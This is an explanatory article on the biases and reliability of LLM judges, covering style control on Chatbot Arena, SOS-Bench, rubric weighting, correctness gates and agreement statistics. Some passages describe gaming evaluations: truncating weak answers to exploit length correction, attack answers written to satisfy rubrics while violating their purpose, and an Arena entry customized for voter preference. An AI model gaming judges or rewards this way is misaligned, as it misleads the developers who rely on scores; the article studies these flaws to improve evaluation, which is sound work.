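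The corrected score can still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the corrected win rate of one Llama-3-8B model ranged from 23% to 29% when only the target length in the prompt changed.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

People also vote for long, well-formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran Chatbot Arena added style to its Bradley-Terry model:

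log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style weight × style difference)

The sum covers length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, the style difference is (A − B) ÷ (A + B), which is then normalised. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02).

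Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time against an equally strong opponent. When LMSYS omitted length, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, or for something else that comes with them.

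The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank, all prompts | Rank, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

In 2025, the site, now called Arena, added emoji and tone to the equation. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked a model to make fun of them. Adding the new terms lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

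Arena has kept changing the equation. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the Search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry, because style affected votes differently there than in chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the preceding turns, so Arena added a term for each bias. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the public package that contains the code for the style-controlled rankings. The style correction in Arena-Hard 2.0 also covers features such as length, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

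Arena has also started to publish separate measures for AI agents. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, tracks signals such as retries and users' disapproval. An index added in October covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive reports of completion. Readers can use these separate signals to see why a model ranks where it does, which they can't learn from a single strength score.

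### What the corrections miss, and what they take away

A regression can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured. The 2024 version of style control left the effect of a cheerful tone in the rankings, and the 2025 version has no term for unjustified confidence or flattery. Controlling for style also doesn't make a judge better at spotting false claims. A model's adjusted strength still reflects everything else the judge or voter liked.

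Corrections can also remove credit for real quality. An answer that explains how air pressure affects boiling will be longer, and for most readers better, than one that only says pasta takes more time to cook in the mountains. If longer answers tend to win because they are more complete, the regression will still attribute those wins to length and lower the scores of models that write complete answers. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make answers both longer and more often correct, and acknowledges that its analysis is observational.

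Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit the same weakness. A developer could cut short a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The worst answers would then also be the shortest, so the regression would attribute their poor results to length and raise the model's corrected score. To prevent this, the researchers added a mild penalty on large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

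Randomised experiments would separate the two effects better, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some. But they would need edits that change length without changing content, and the controlled tests show that such edits are hard to make.

### SOS-Bench, a check against known answers

A different approach is to compare the rankings with tests whose answers don't depend on a judge's taste. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues first looked at eight leading models on four existing benchmarks. Two of these, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM, use questions with known answers, unlike Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard.

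| Benchmarks | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two preference benchmarks agree fairly well with each other and less well with the other two. Human votes also agree more closely with the known answers than the LLM judge does. However, with only eight models, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.40, and from about 0.2 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. Choosing only leading models also tends to lower correlations, because their scores are close together. A benchmark of open-ended requests could also legitimately rank models differently from an exam.

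Feuer and colleagues then assembled SOS-Bench (the letters stand for "Substance Outweighs Style") from 19 existing benchmarks. It has 152,380 test items in three parts:

| Part | What it includes | Items |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | academic questions, mathematics, coding, reasoning | 22,550 |
| Instruction following | requirements that a program can check | 740 |
| Safety | harmful requests, toxicity, social bias, needless refusals | 129,090 |

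The parts correspond loosely to honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, a common set of goals for AI assistants. A model needs accurate information to give truthful answers, but it can have that information and still give misleading ones, and Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge. The "world knowledge" part also includes tests of mathematics and coding. A single test of social bias supplies 45% of the items in the safety part.

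### Preference training and world knowledge

Feuer and colleagues used SOS-Bench to study how training affects a model. Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two stages, and in the first, the model learns to imitate example answers. More data in this stage improved scores on all three parts of SOS-Bench. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern.

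The second stage is preference optimization. The researchers compared three Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO, the method used to train the top scorer in their style experiments. The preference data for all three came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers.

| First-stage data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
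| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled while its world knowledge fell by 1.8 points. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have seen a great success and no sign of the loss. The fall is small but larger than the margins of error, which are 0.5 points for each score. (The trained Magpie model scored 67.8 in the style experiments, with a different judge and different instructions, so the two scores aren't comparable.)

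Safety rose by 5 points for the Magpie model and slightly for the other two. Instruction following improved in two of the three cases, but with only 740 items, the margins of error of about 3.5 points are wider than any of the changes. For many uses, a safer assistant that knows slightly less might be a fair exchange, but a single Arena-Hard score would not show the developer that safety had risen and knowledge had fallen.

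The knowledge loss also depends on the training method. Feuer and colleagues tried five methods on the UltraChat model. ORPO, which combines the two stages, raised the Arena-Hard score to 11.5 and world knowledge slightly, to 23.6, but lowered safety by almost 5 points. IPO, a variant of DPO, gave the highest Arena-Hard score, 15.7, and the lowest world knowledge, 21.3. No method improved on the starting model in every part. The size of the Arena-Hard gains is uncertain because the paper gives the starting model's score as 4.36 in this comparison and 9.2 in the other.

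Earlier work had found such losses of knowledge only in small models like these. The researchers thought another preference dataset might change the results considerably, but they didn't test one. The experiment also can't show that GPT-4's preference for style caused the loss. That would take a second run on the same pairs of answers, with labels based on correctness alone.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

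How a judge weighs correctness against style matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because training changes the model's answers to fit that weighting. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can be the judge's overall verdict or the sum of its scores on individual criteria.

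Suppose that each small update multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(step × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average level of any quality changes by approximately

change in average quality = step × covariance of that quality with the reward

If the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and style, and the two are uncorrelated, each one's covariance with the reward is its weight times its variance. Even with equal weights, style improves ten times as fast as correctness if the model's answers to a prompt vary a lot in style (a variance of 1) but are nearly all equally correct (a variance of 0.1). A judge that gives style more weight widens the gap, and one that can't detect errors puts no pressure on the model to be correct.

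On a leaderboard, a judge's odd preference affects only the answers that happen to trigger it. When the judge's scores are used as a training reward, the model also learns to produce more of those answers. A statistical correction to the final ranking comes too late to prevent this, but developers can put a length penalty in the reward itself.

Developers can train a model for a leaderboard's preferences, as Meta did for Chatbot Arena, where the preferences come from human voters instead of an LLM judge. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version it released to the public. Willison (2025) reproduces the site's statement, which calls the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and says that Meta should have made this clearer. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version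 to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

Voters favoured the experimental model for some time. LMArena ran an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit on data released that July, and the model came ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It dropped after LMArena adjusted for formatting, emoji and tone, which suggests that its rank was partly due to presentation. The statement doesn't describe how Meta customized the model, and none of these rankings measured whether its answers had become less accurate.

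## Setting the weights explicitly

A developer who wants correctness to outweigh style can say so in the judge's prompt, or can collect separate verdicts on each and combine them with a formula. A formula gives the developer more exact control over the weights, but also more responsibility for choosing them.

### Stating priorities in the prompt

The simplest method is to add a sentence such as "correctness matters more than style" to the instructions. The judge still returns a single verdict on the whole answer, so the developer can't tell how closely it followed the instruction.

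There is little evidence that setting the weights explicitly works reliably. Yorke's accuracy-first instructions changed only slightly more outcomes than an ordinary rerun did. The style notes from Ji and colleagues' extractor made two of four judges more sensitive to style.

The same wording can also have opposite effects on different judges. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked judges whether research reports and records of coding sessions met individual written requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On the coding records, a prompt requiring that each requirement be met explicitly and completely raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. Developers who switch judge models should therefore retest the wording.

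Longer instructions can also make a judge less accurate. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite grading rubrics with more explicit rules, an expert persona and examples of difficult cases. They measured error as the average distance from the human grade, as a percentage of the grading scale. GPT-4.1's error stayed at about 13% on school essays but rose from 10% to 44% on HarmBench, where the judge rates how far a model complied with a harmful request.

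### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

The developer can instead send the judge the question, the answer and a single criterion, and repeat this for every criterion. A program then adds up the scores:

total = (weight of correctness × correctness score) + (weight of style × style score) + …

The judge no longer decides how much each criterion counts, and separate requests also reduce the halo effect, though they don't remove it.

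The benefit of checking one requirement per call seems to depend on how much the judge has to read. In Peng and colleagues' study, the research reports averaged about 7,000 tokens, and checking several requirements in one call changed accuracy only slightly, with mixed results. The coding records averaged 49,000 tokens, and every judge did worse on them with four or five requirements per call than with one, often by more than 10 points.

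*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two methods in September 2026, using three inexpensive LLM judges and 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. Its main question was whether "decision models", which return probabilities without writing text, could replace LLM judges. With either method, each of the two decision models was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The LLM judges' own accuracy could still have differed by a few points between the methods without affecting that conclusion.

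Separate scoring doesn't remove errors that judges share. In the main runs, which used one request per criterion, the LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 50%. Separate requests also cost more, though the cost rises much more slowly than the number of requests.

### Written weights and effective weights

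Even when a program adds up the scores, the written weights don't determine how much each criterion influences the result. A criterion on which all answers get nearly the same score can't do much to separate them, whatever its weight. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in total scores that it accounts for. If the criteria are uncorrelated, this is

effective weight = (weight² × variance of the criterion's scores) ÷ (sum of the same product over all criteria)

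Suppose correctness and style each have a weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.0. Correctness contributes 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 to the variance of the total, and style contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The effective weight of correctness is its share of the variance, 0.0225 ÷ 0.2725, or about 8%.

When criteria are correlated, the formula becomes

effective weight = (weight × covariance of the criterion with the total) ÷ variance of the total

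Correctness and style labels have a correlation of about 0.81 in the 2024 Arena-Hard data, which would raise the effective weight of correctness in this example to 21%. The increase might not mean that correctness matters more, because a halo effect can produce the same correlation.

The usual correction is to standardize each criterion's scores before applying the weights, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the effect for uncorrelated scores.

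| Scores | Written weights, correctness and style | Effective weight of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.5 and 0.5 | 8% |
| Raw | 0.8 and 0.2 | 59% |
| Standardized | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Standardized | 0.8 and 0.2 | 94% |

Even after standardizing, effective weights of 80% and 20% require written weights in a ratio of 2 to 1, not 0.8 and 0.2, because the formula squares the weights.

### When standardizing is wrong

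Standardizing the scores on a criterion is a mistake if they differ little because the answers are about equally good. Most of the variation may then be random error, which dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies. If every answer is correct and the judge's correctness scores range from 4.8 to 5 by chance, standardizing gives that random error as much influence as real differences in style.

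Standardizing is also wrong when someone deliberately chose what the units mean. If a panel has decided that a dangerous error should count ten times as much as a missing detail, standardizing replaces that ratio with one that depends on the current batch of answers. Adding a few very inaccurate models to a leaderboard would increase the spread of correctness scores and so reduce the weight of each correctness point. Two other models could then swap ranks even though their answers hadn't changed.

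Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested a related correction. They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it minus its average score for answers that don't. A criterion's influence on the average total score is its weight times its gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains on the PointRubric dataset averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, so equally weighted criteria had quite unequal influence.

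The researchers used gold labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, then checked how often the judge ranked a whole group of answers correctly. The share of correctly ranked groups fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another, even though the right order depended only on how many criteria each answer satisfied, which should have favoured equal gains.

Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies noise, since a small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell which answers satisfy the criterion. Unequal gains can also help by giving more influence to criteria that the judge recognizes clearly, but they can do harm when they favour the worse answer. The original scores ordered only 86.44% of pairs correctly in that case, compared with 99.00% when the inequality favoured the better answer. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend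 limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers, instead of equalizing the gains. Mistral-7B is a small, old judge, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

### Checklists with fixed points

A checklist replaces graded scores with yes/no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. OpenAI's HealthBench uses this method for 5,000 health conversations, with criteria and point values written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for misinformation and harmful suggestions. The score is

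score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points available

and the program raises any negative result to 0.

Suppose 40 positive points are available, and an answer earns all of them but also gives harmful advice worth −10. It scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If only 10 positive points were available and the answer earned them all, the same advice would reduce its score to 0. A point value therefore carries the same weight within one question but not across the benchmark. A long list of easy positive criteria also reduces the effect of each penalty.

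HealthBench requires a separate verdict on each criterion. Before using these criteria to grade Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 graded responses. Agreement was 0.707 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where 1 is perfect), close to the 0.709 that HealthBench's developers had reported. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three newer LLM judges agreed with the physicians' majority on 70% to 80% of HealthBench verdicts. So although the physicians' point values are exact, they multiply yes/no verdicts that are often wrong or disputed.

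Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error in such verdicts. In one, the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of a written requirement. For example, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant had hidden instructions to refuse without mentioning the rule, but it named the rule when it refused. The judge still decided that the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, apparently because the refusal itself was right.

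In the other kind of error, the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the checklist item. If an item requires the answer to link altitude to a lower boiling point, for example, a judge might reject a correct explanation because it doesn't mention air pressure. If air pressure has its own item, the answer would lose points twice for the same omission.

Strictness varied with the task as well as the judge. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required in coding sessions, but accepted partial reasoning in research reports. A yes/no item has no partial credit, so one lenient verdict on an important requirement awards all its points. The best judges were still about as accurate as the human annotators. On the research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the annotators reached 94.5%. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, and the annotators reached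 90.5%.

Important criteria aren't necessarily easier to judge. *Autorubric* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to check reports from three AI research systems against 931 yes/no criteria, taken from a benchmark that gives each one a weight from 1 to 3.

| Weight | Meaning | Verdicts compared | Kappa between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nice to have | 990 | 0.477 |
| 2 | supporting point | 1,422 | 0.566 |
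| 3 | core finding | 381 | 0.532 |

The two judges, Gemini and Claude, agreed slightly better on core findings than on optional details, but no better than on supporting points. Kappa was only 0.314 on the core findings of the highest-scoring system. These figures measure only agreement, so they don't show which judge was right. Most of the disagreement was about strictness. In 452 of 600 cases, Gemini accepted a criterion that Claude rejected.

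A program also needs a rule for criteria the judge can't assess. By default, Autorubric leaves them out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2, and the judge can't verify the facts, style determines the entire score. Counting unverified claims as false would avoid this but would penalize true claims about obscure subjects. The developer can reduce the problem by giving the judge a source.

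### Whether splitting a rubric improves grading

The RAND report recommends putting the whole rubric in a single prompt by default, and compares this with two ways of dividing the work. For answers to 48 biology questions, where experts had listed between 1 and 22 items to look for, the judge checked one item per call and a program counted the items found. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale.

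| Judge | Whole rubric in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 |

Splitting the list seems to have helped the weaker judges and slightly hurt the stronger ones, though with so few answers most of the differences could be due to chance.

For the school essays and HarmBench, a model divided the general rubric into weighted subcriteria. An optimization program then chose the weights that worked best on 85 artificial examples. On both benchmarks, all five judges had higher error with the weighted subcriteria than with the whole rubric. GPT-4.1's error rose from 13.4% to 13.6% on the essays and from 9.8% to 23.5% on HarmBench.

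This is evidence against fitting weights to artificial answers, but weaker evidence against explicit weights in general. The experts had given each essay one overall grade, so a judge that did the same was imitating their method. A weighted sum might have matched those grades less well even if it followed the developer's priorities better. The report's most prominent result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing newer judges with weaker ones that used the same whole-rubric prompt, so it doesn't show which method is better.

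### A fixed sum or the judge's discretion

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared fixed weights with judge discretion in reinforcement learning. A language model wrote a rubric for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer, and labelled every criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Qwen2.5-7B, the model under training, then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them in one of two ways:

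- **Explicit combination:** the judge gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and a program divided the weights of the criteria met by the sum of all the weights. Essential criteria counted 1.0, pitfalls avoided 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.
- **Implicit combination:** the judge read all the criteria with their labels and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Implicit combination gave the best results overall. It beat training with a judge that had no rubric by relative margins of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed sum as easier to interpret but potentially brittle and hard to tune.

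One of their rubrics shows why discretion might help. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3, and recommending the safe dose of about 150 mEq counts for 1.0. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 81%. An answer with the safe dose that omits the worked calculation, the patient's data and an optional remark scores 3.6 ÷ 5.3, or 68%. A judge free to combine the criteria could recognize that the dangerous dose makes the first answer unacceptable. With fixed weights, the score reflects this only if the rubric's author anticipated the problem.

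However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discretion, because one method adds up yes/no verdicts while the other uses a ten-point rating that can record partial success. The researchers also set the explicit weights by hand and didn't compare them with tuned ones. A fairer test would have a program combine the judge's graded criterion scores using several sets of weights, then compare the results with the judge's own overall rating. GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models on HealthBench, so models that had learned to score well with it during training may have had an advantage there.

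The labels may have had little effect. In a further test, removing them raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The paper gives 35.9% elsewhere for what appears to be nearly the same set-up as the 37.2%, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The implicit method's success therefore isn't evidence that the judge followed the stated priorities. The judge may instead have applied sensible weights of its own, but nobody estimated them.

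### Weights that follow the judge's certainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, set weights by how certain the judge is about each verdict. Their method, conformal weighting, has four steps:

1. Ask the judge about each criterion in six differently worded prompts with the same meaning.
2. Take the majority verdict, and measure how far the average vote is from it. Unanimous votes have a distance of 0, and a 4–2 split has a distance of one third.
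3. Compare this distance with the distances between average votes and gold labels on about 2,000 earlier judgments. The raw weight is approximately the share of those distances that are at least as large.
4. Divide the raw weights by their sum, and add up the weights of the criteria that the answer met.

The method chose the preferred answer more often than equal weights did in all 15 comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and three judges. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on RubricBench and from 62.5% to 75.9% on part of RewardBench 2. Part of the gain came from replacing single verdicts with majority votes over six prompts, which raised RewardBench 2 accuracy to 68.2% even with equal weights.

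Because the method weights criteria by certainty, it can give too little weight to an important criterion when the judge is unsure about it. Suppose an answer passes a style criterion unanimously and fails a correctness criterion by 4 votes to 2. If 15% of the earlier distances were at least one third, the raw weights are 1 for style and 0.15 for correctness. The judge's doubt about the error then raises the score from 50% under equal weights to 1 ÷ 1.15, or 87%. Multiplying the certainty weights by importance weights would help, but the paper doesn't test this.

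Pan and colleagues prove that the method rarely gives a very low weight to a correct verdict. For any threshold *a* between 0 and 1, the probability that a verdict is correct and has a raw weight of at most *a* is no more than *a*. The proof assumes that new judgments resemble the earlier ones, which may stop being true as training changes the model's answers. The method can also still give a high weight to a confident mistake. If the judge accepts the false cooking tip under all six wordings, that verdict gets the maximum raw weight.

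### A correctness gate

With a correctness gate, no amount of style can make up for a factual error. The judge first decides whether the answer is correct. If so, a program calculates the weighted sum as usual. If not, the answer gets 0, or a score no higher than a set limit.

A large enough weight can have the same effect on rankings. If every criterion is yes/no and correctness has more weight than all the others combined, a correct answer always beats an incorrect one. In the bicarbonate rubric, the safe dose would need a weight above 4.3 instead of 1.0. With graded scores this isn't enough, because a small difference in correctness can still be outweighed by a large difference in style.

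Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested something close to a gate, written in words instead of code. A model edited rubrics to close loopholes, choosing from seven kinds of change, including maximum scores for answers with certain faults and "non-compensation rules", which presumably stop a strength in one area from making up for a failing in another. To test the rubrics, an attacking model wrote answers designed to score well while violating the purpose of a criterion, and a third model checked whether they did. After editing, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed. The researchers report one result for all seven kinds of edit together, so the contribution of the gate-like rules is unknown.

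A gate can't stop an error the judge misses, and it makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and the judge detects 14 of them but also wrongly flags 4 of the 80 correct answers. The gate blocks all 18 flagged answers, and the 6 answers with undetected errors can still win on style. With a weighted sum, the 4 correct answers would have lost only some of their points.

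A gate's criterion therefore needs a narrow definition. In the five-criterion Arena-Hard prompt, correctness also covers typos and following instructions, so a gate on that criterion could reject an accurate answer for one misspelt word. A better rule for medical advice might be "contains no false claim that could change the treatment". Gates also work badly as a training reward when a model fails most of the time. If all 16 answers to a question get 0, the scores don't show which was closest to being right. Setting the maximum score for failed answers above 0 would preserve some differences between them.

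### Choosing and documenting the weights

The people who choose the weights should understand how each kind of error affects the user. For medical advice, they should be clinicians, preferably with patients' views on tone and clarity. For a customer-service assistant, they might be staff who handle complaints. A model can draft the criteria, but it should have reference answers to work from. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, training with model-written rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 35.9% when the model writing them had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics.

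Choosing good criteria can matter more than adjusting their weights. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-checked rubrics with model-written ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy with equal weights fell from 78.0% to 50.1%, no better than guessing. Conformal weighting recovered only 1.4 points. Developers can also fit weights to human preferences, as *JudgeProfile* did with existing labels, but any style bias in the labels then passes into the weights.

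One set of weights rarely suits every task, so a developer could use separate weights for, say, medical questions and birthday poems. Each prompt should be assigned to a category before anyone sees the answers. If the judge chose the category after reading the answers, a preference for one answer could bias it toward the category whose weights favour that answer.

Roy and colleagues treat a rubric as the specification of a measurement, so that changing the rubric changes what the judge measures. Published scores should therefore name the version of the rubric as well as the judge model. A useful record would include:

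- the exact criteria, weights and formula, with any gates, limits and rules for criteria the judge couldn't assess
- who chose the weights, for what use, and what evidence they had
- the spread of each criterion's scores, the correlations between them, and the resulting effective weights
- a few conflict cases, such as the two pasta answers, with the intended winner decided in advance

Saved software settings may not be enough to repeat an evaluation. Autorubric, for example, stores selected settings and a random seed, but according to its documentation, exact reconstruction also requires the code and inputs.

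The record can also include the weight at which a conclusion changes. Suppose model P averages 0.90 on correctness and 0.60 on style, while model Q averages 0.80 and 0.75. P leads by 0.10 on correctness and trails by 0.15 on style, so it ranks higher only if correctness has more than 60% of the weight. Readers who disagree with the developer's weights can then see whether their own would put Q first.

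## Measuring how reliable a judge is

Reliability is how consistent a judge's verdicts stay when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers. Without that consistency, carefully chosen weights are of little use. Researchers use the word loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy and freedom from bias as parts of reliability, while Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, stress that a reliable judge can be consistently wrong. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates consistency from validity, which is whether the verdicts measure the right quality.

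Each source of inconsistency needs its own test:

| What changes | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | Krippendorff's alpha across runs |
| Order of the answers | share of verdicts that flip, and share of wins for the first answer |
| Wording of the prompt | share of verdicts that change, compared with the share that change in plain reruns |
| Judge model or version | average difference in score, and intraclass correlation |
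| Language or subject | error rates against gold labels, separately for each group |

### Agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, which can be high even for a useless judge. If 90 of 100 answers are correct according to gold labels, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the labels 90% of the time.

| | Gold: pass | Gold: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 89 | 9 |
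| Judge: fail | 1 | 1 |

The judge agrees with the gold labels on 90 answers, but so would a judge that passed everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if passes were assigned at random while the judge's and gold labels' pass rates stayed the same. Those rates are 98% for the judge and 90% for the gold labels, so chance agreement is (0.98 × 0.90) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.884. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.884) ÷ (1 − 0.884), or about 0.14. The error rates are easier to interpret. The judge passed 9 of the 10 wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 90%, and failed 1 of the 90 correct ones, a false-reject rate of 1.1%.

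Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. A judge that mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong answers has 90% agreement on any mix, but its kappa is 0.80 when half of the answers are correct and 0.59 when nine tenths are. One label often dominates in safety evaluation, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures.

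Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if they are calculated on the same items. *Reliability without Validity* found that raw agreement with MT-Bench's human votes exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. For example, 85% agreement went with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement of about one third, which the paper gives as the reason for the gap, would only lower kappa to (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, because the agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties and the kappa values apparently don't.

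Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can treat a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a three-point one. Alpha is 0.12 for the 100 answers above. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cites the usual convention that alpha is acceptable above 0.67 and good above 0.80.

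### Repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a news summary is consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
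| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On the SummEval summaries, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and for consistency with the article, but poorly for fluency.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero makes a judge far more repeatable, but not more accurate. Qwen's balanced accuracy on SummaC was 79.2% without random sampling, about the same as its average of 79.4% over single runs with sampling. A majority vote over three sampled runs reached 80.6%. The other two judges showed the same pattern, so fixing the output mainly hides a judge's uncertainty.

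Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran judges 100 times on each question, changing only the random seed. Each time, the judge picked the best of five answers. In a preliminary test with three judges, the agreement between them ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 depending on the seeds, but half of the values fell between 0.395 and 0.469.

They argue for measuring consistency with McDonald's omega. If errors in different runs are unrelated, it is

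omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

Here a loading measures how strongly one run is related to the judgment that all runs share. This formula gives the reliability of all the runs combined, which can be far higher than that of a single verdict. If only 10% of the variance in each run reflects the shared judgment, omega over 100 runs is still 10 ÷ 10.9, or 0.92. Benchmark developers who run their judge once should not report that figure. The five answers also appeared in the same order in all 100 runs, so omega would count a steady preference for a position as part of the judge's true opinion.

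Sunkavalli also measured repeatability in his essay audit, at a temperature of 0.7. For nine of the twelve judges, a single call was enough to reach a dependability of 0.80, meaning that at most a fifth of the variance in a judge's scores came from differences between repeats. The other three needed the average of two calls. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's averaged scores were further from the human scores than two trained raters' scores were from each other.

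### Answer order

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different winner when the two answers swap places. Position bias can be measured as how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50%.

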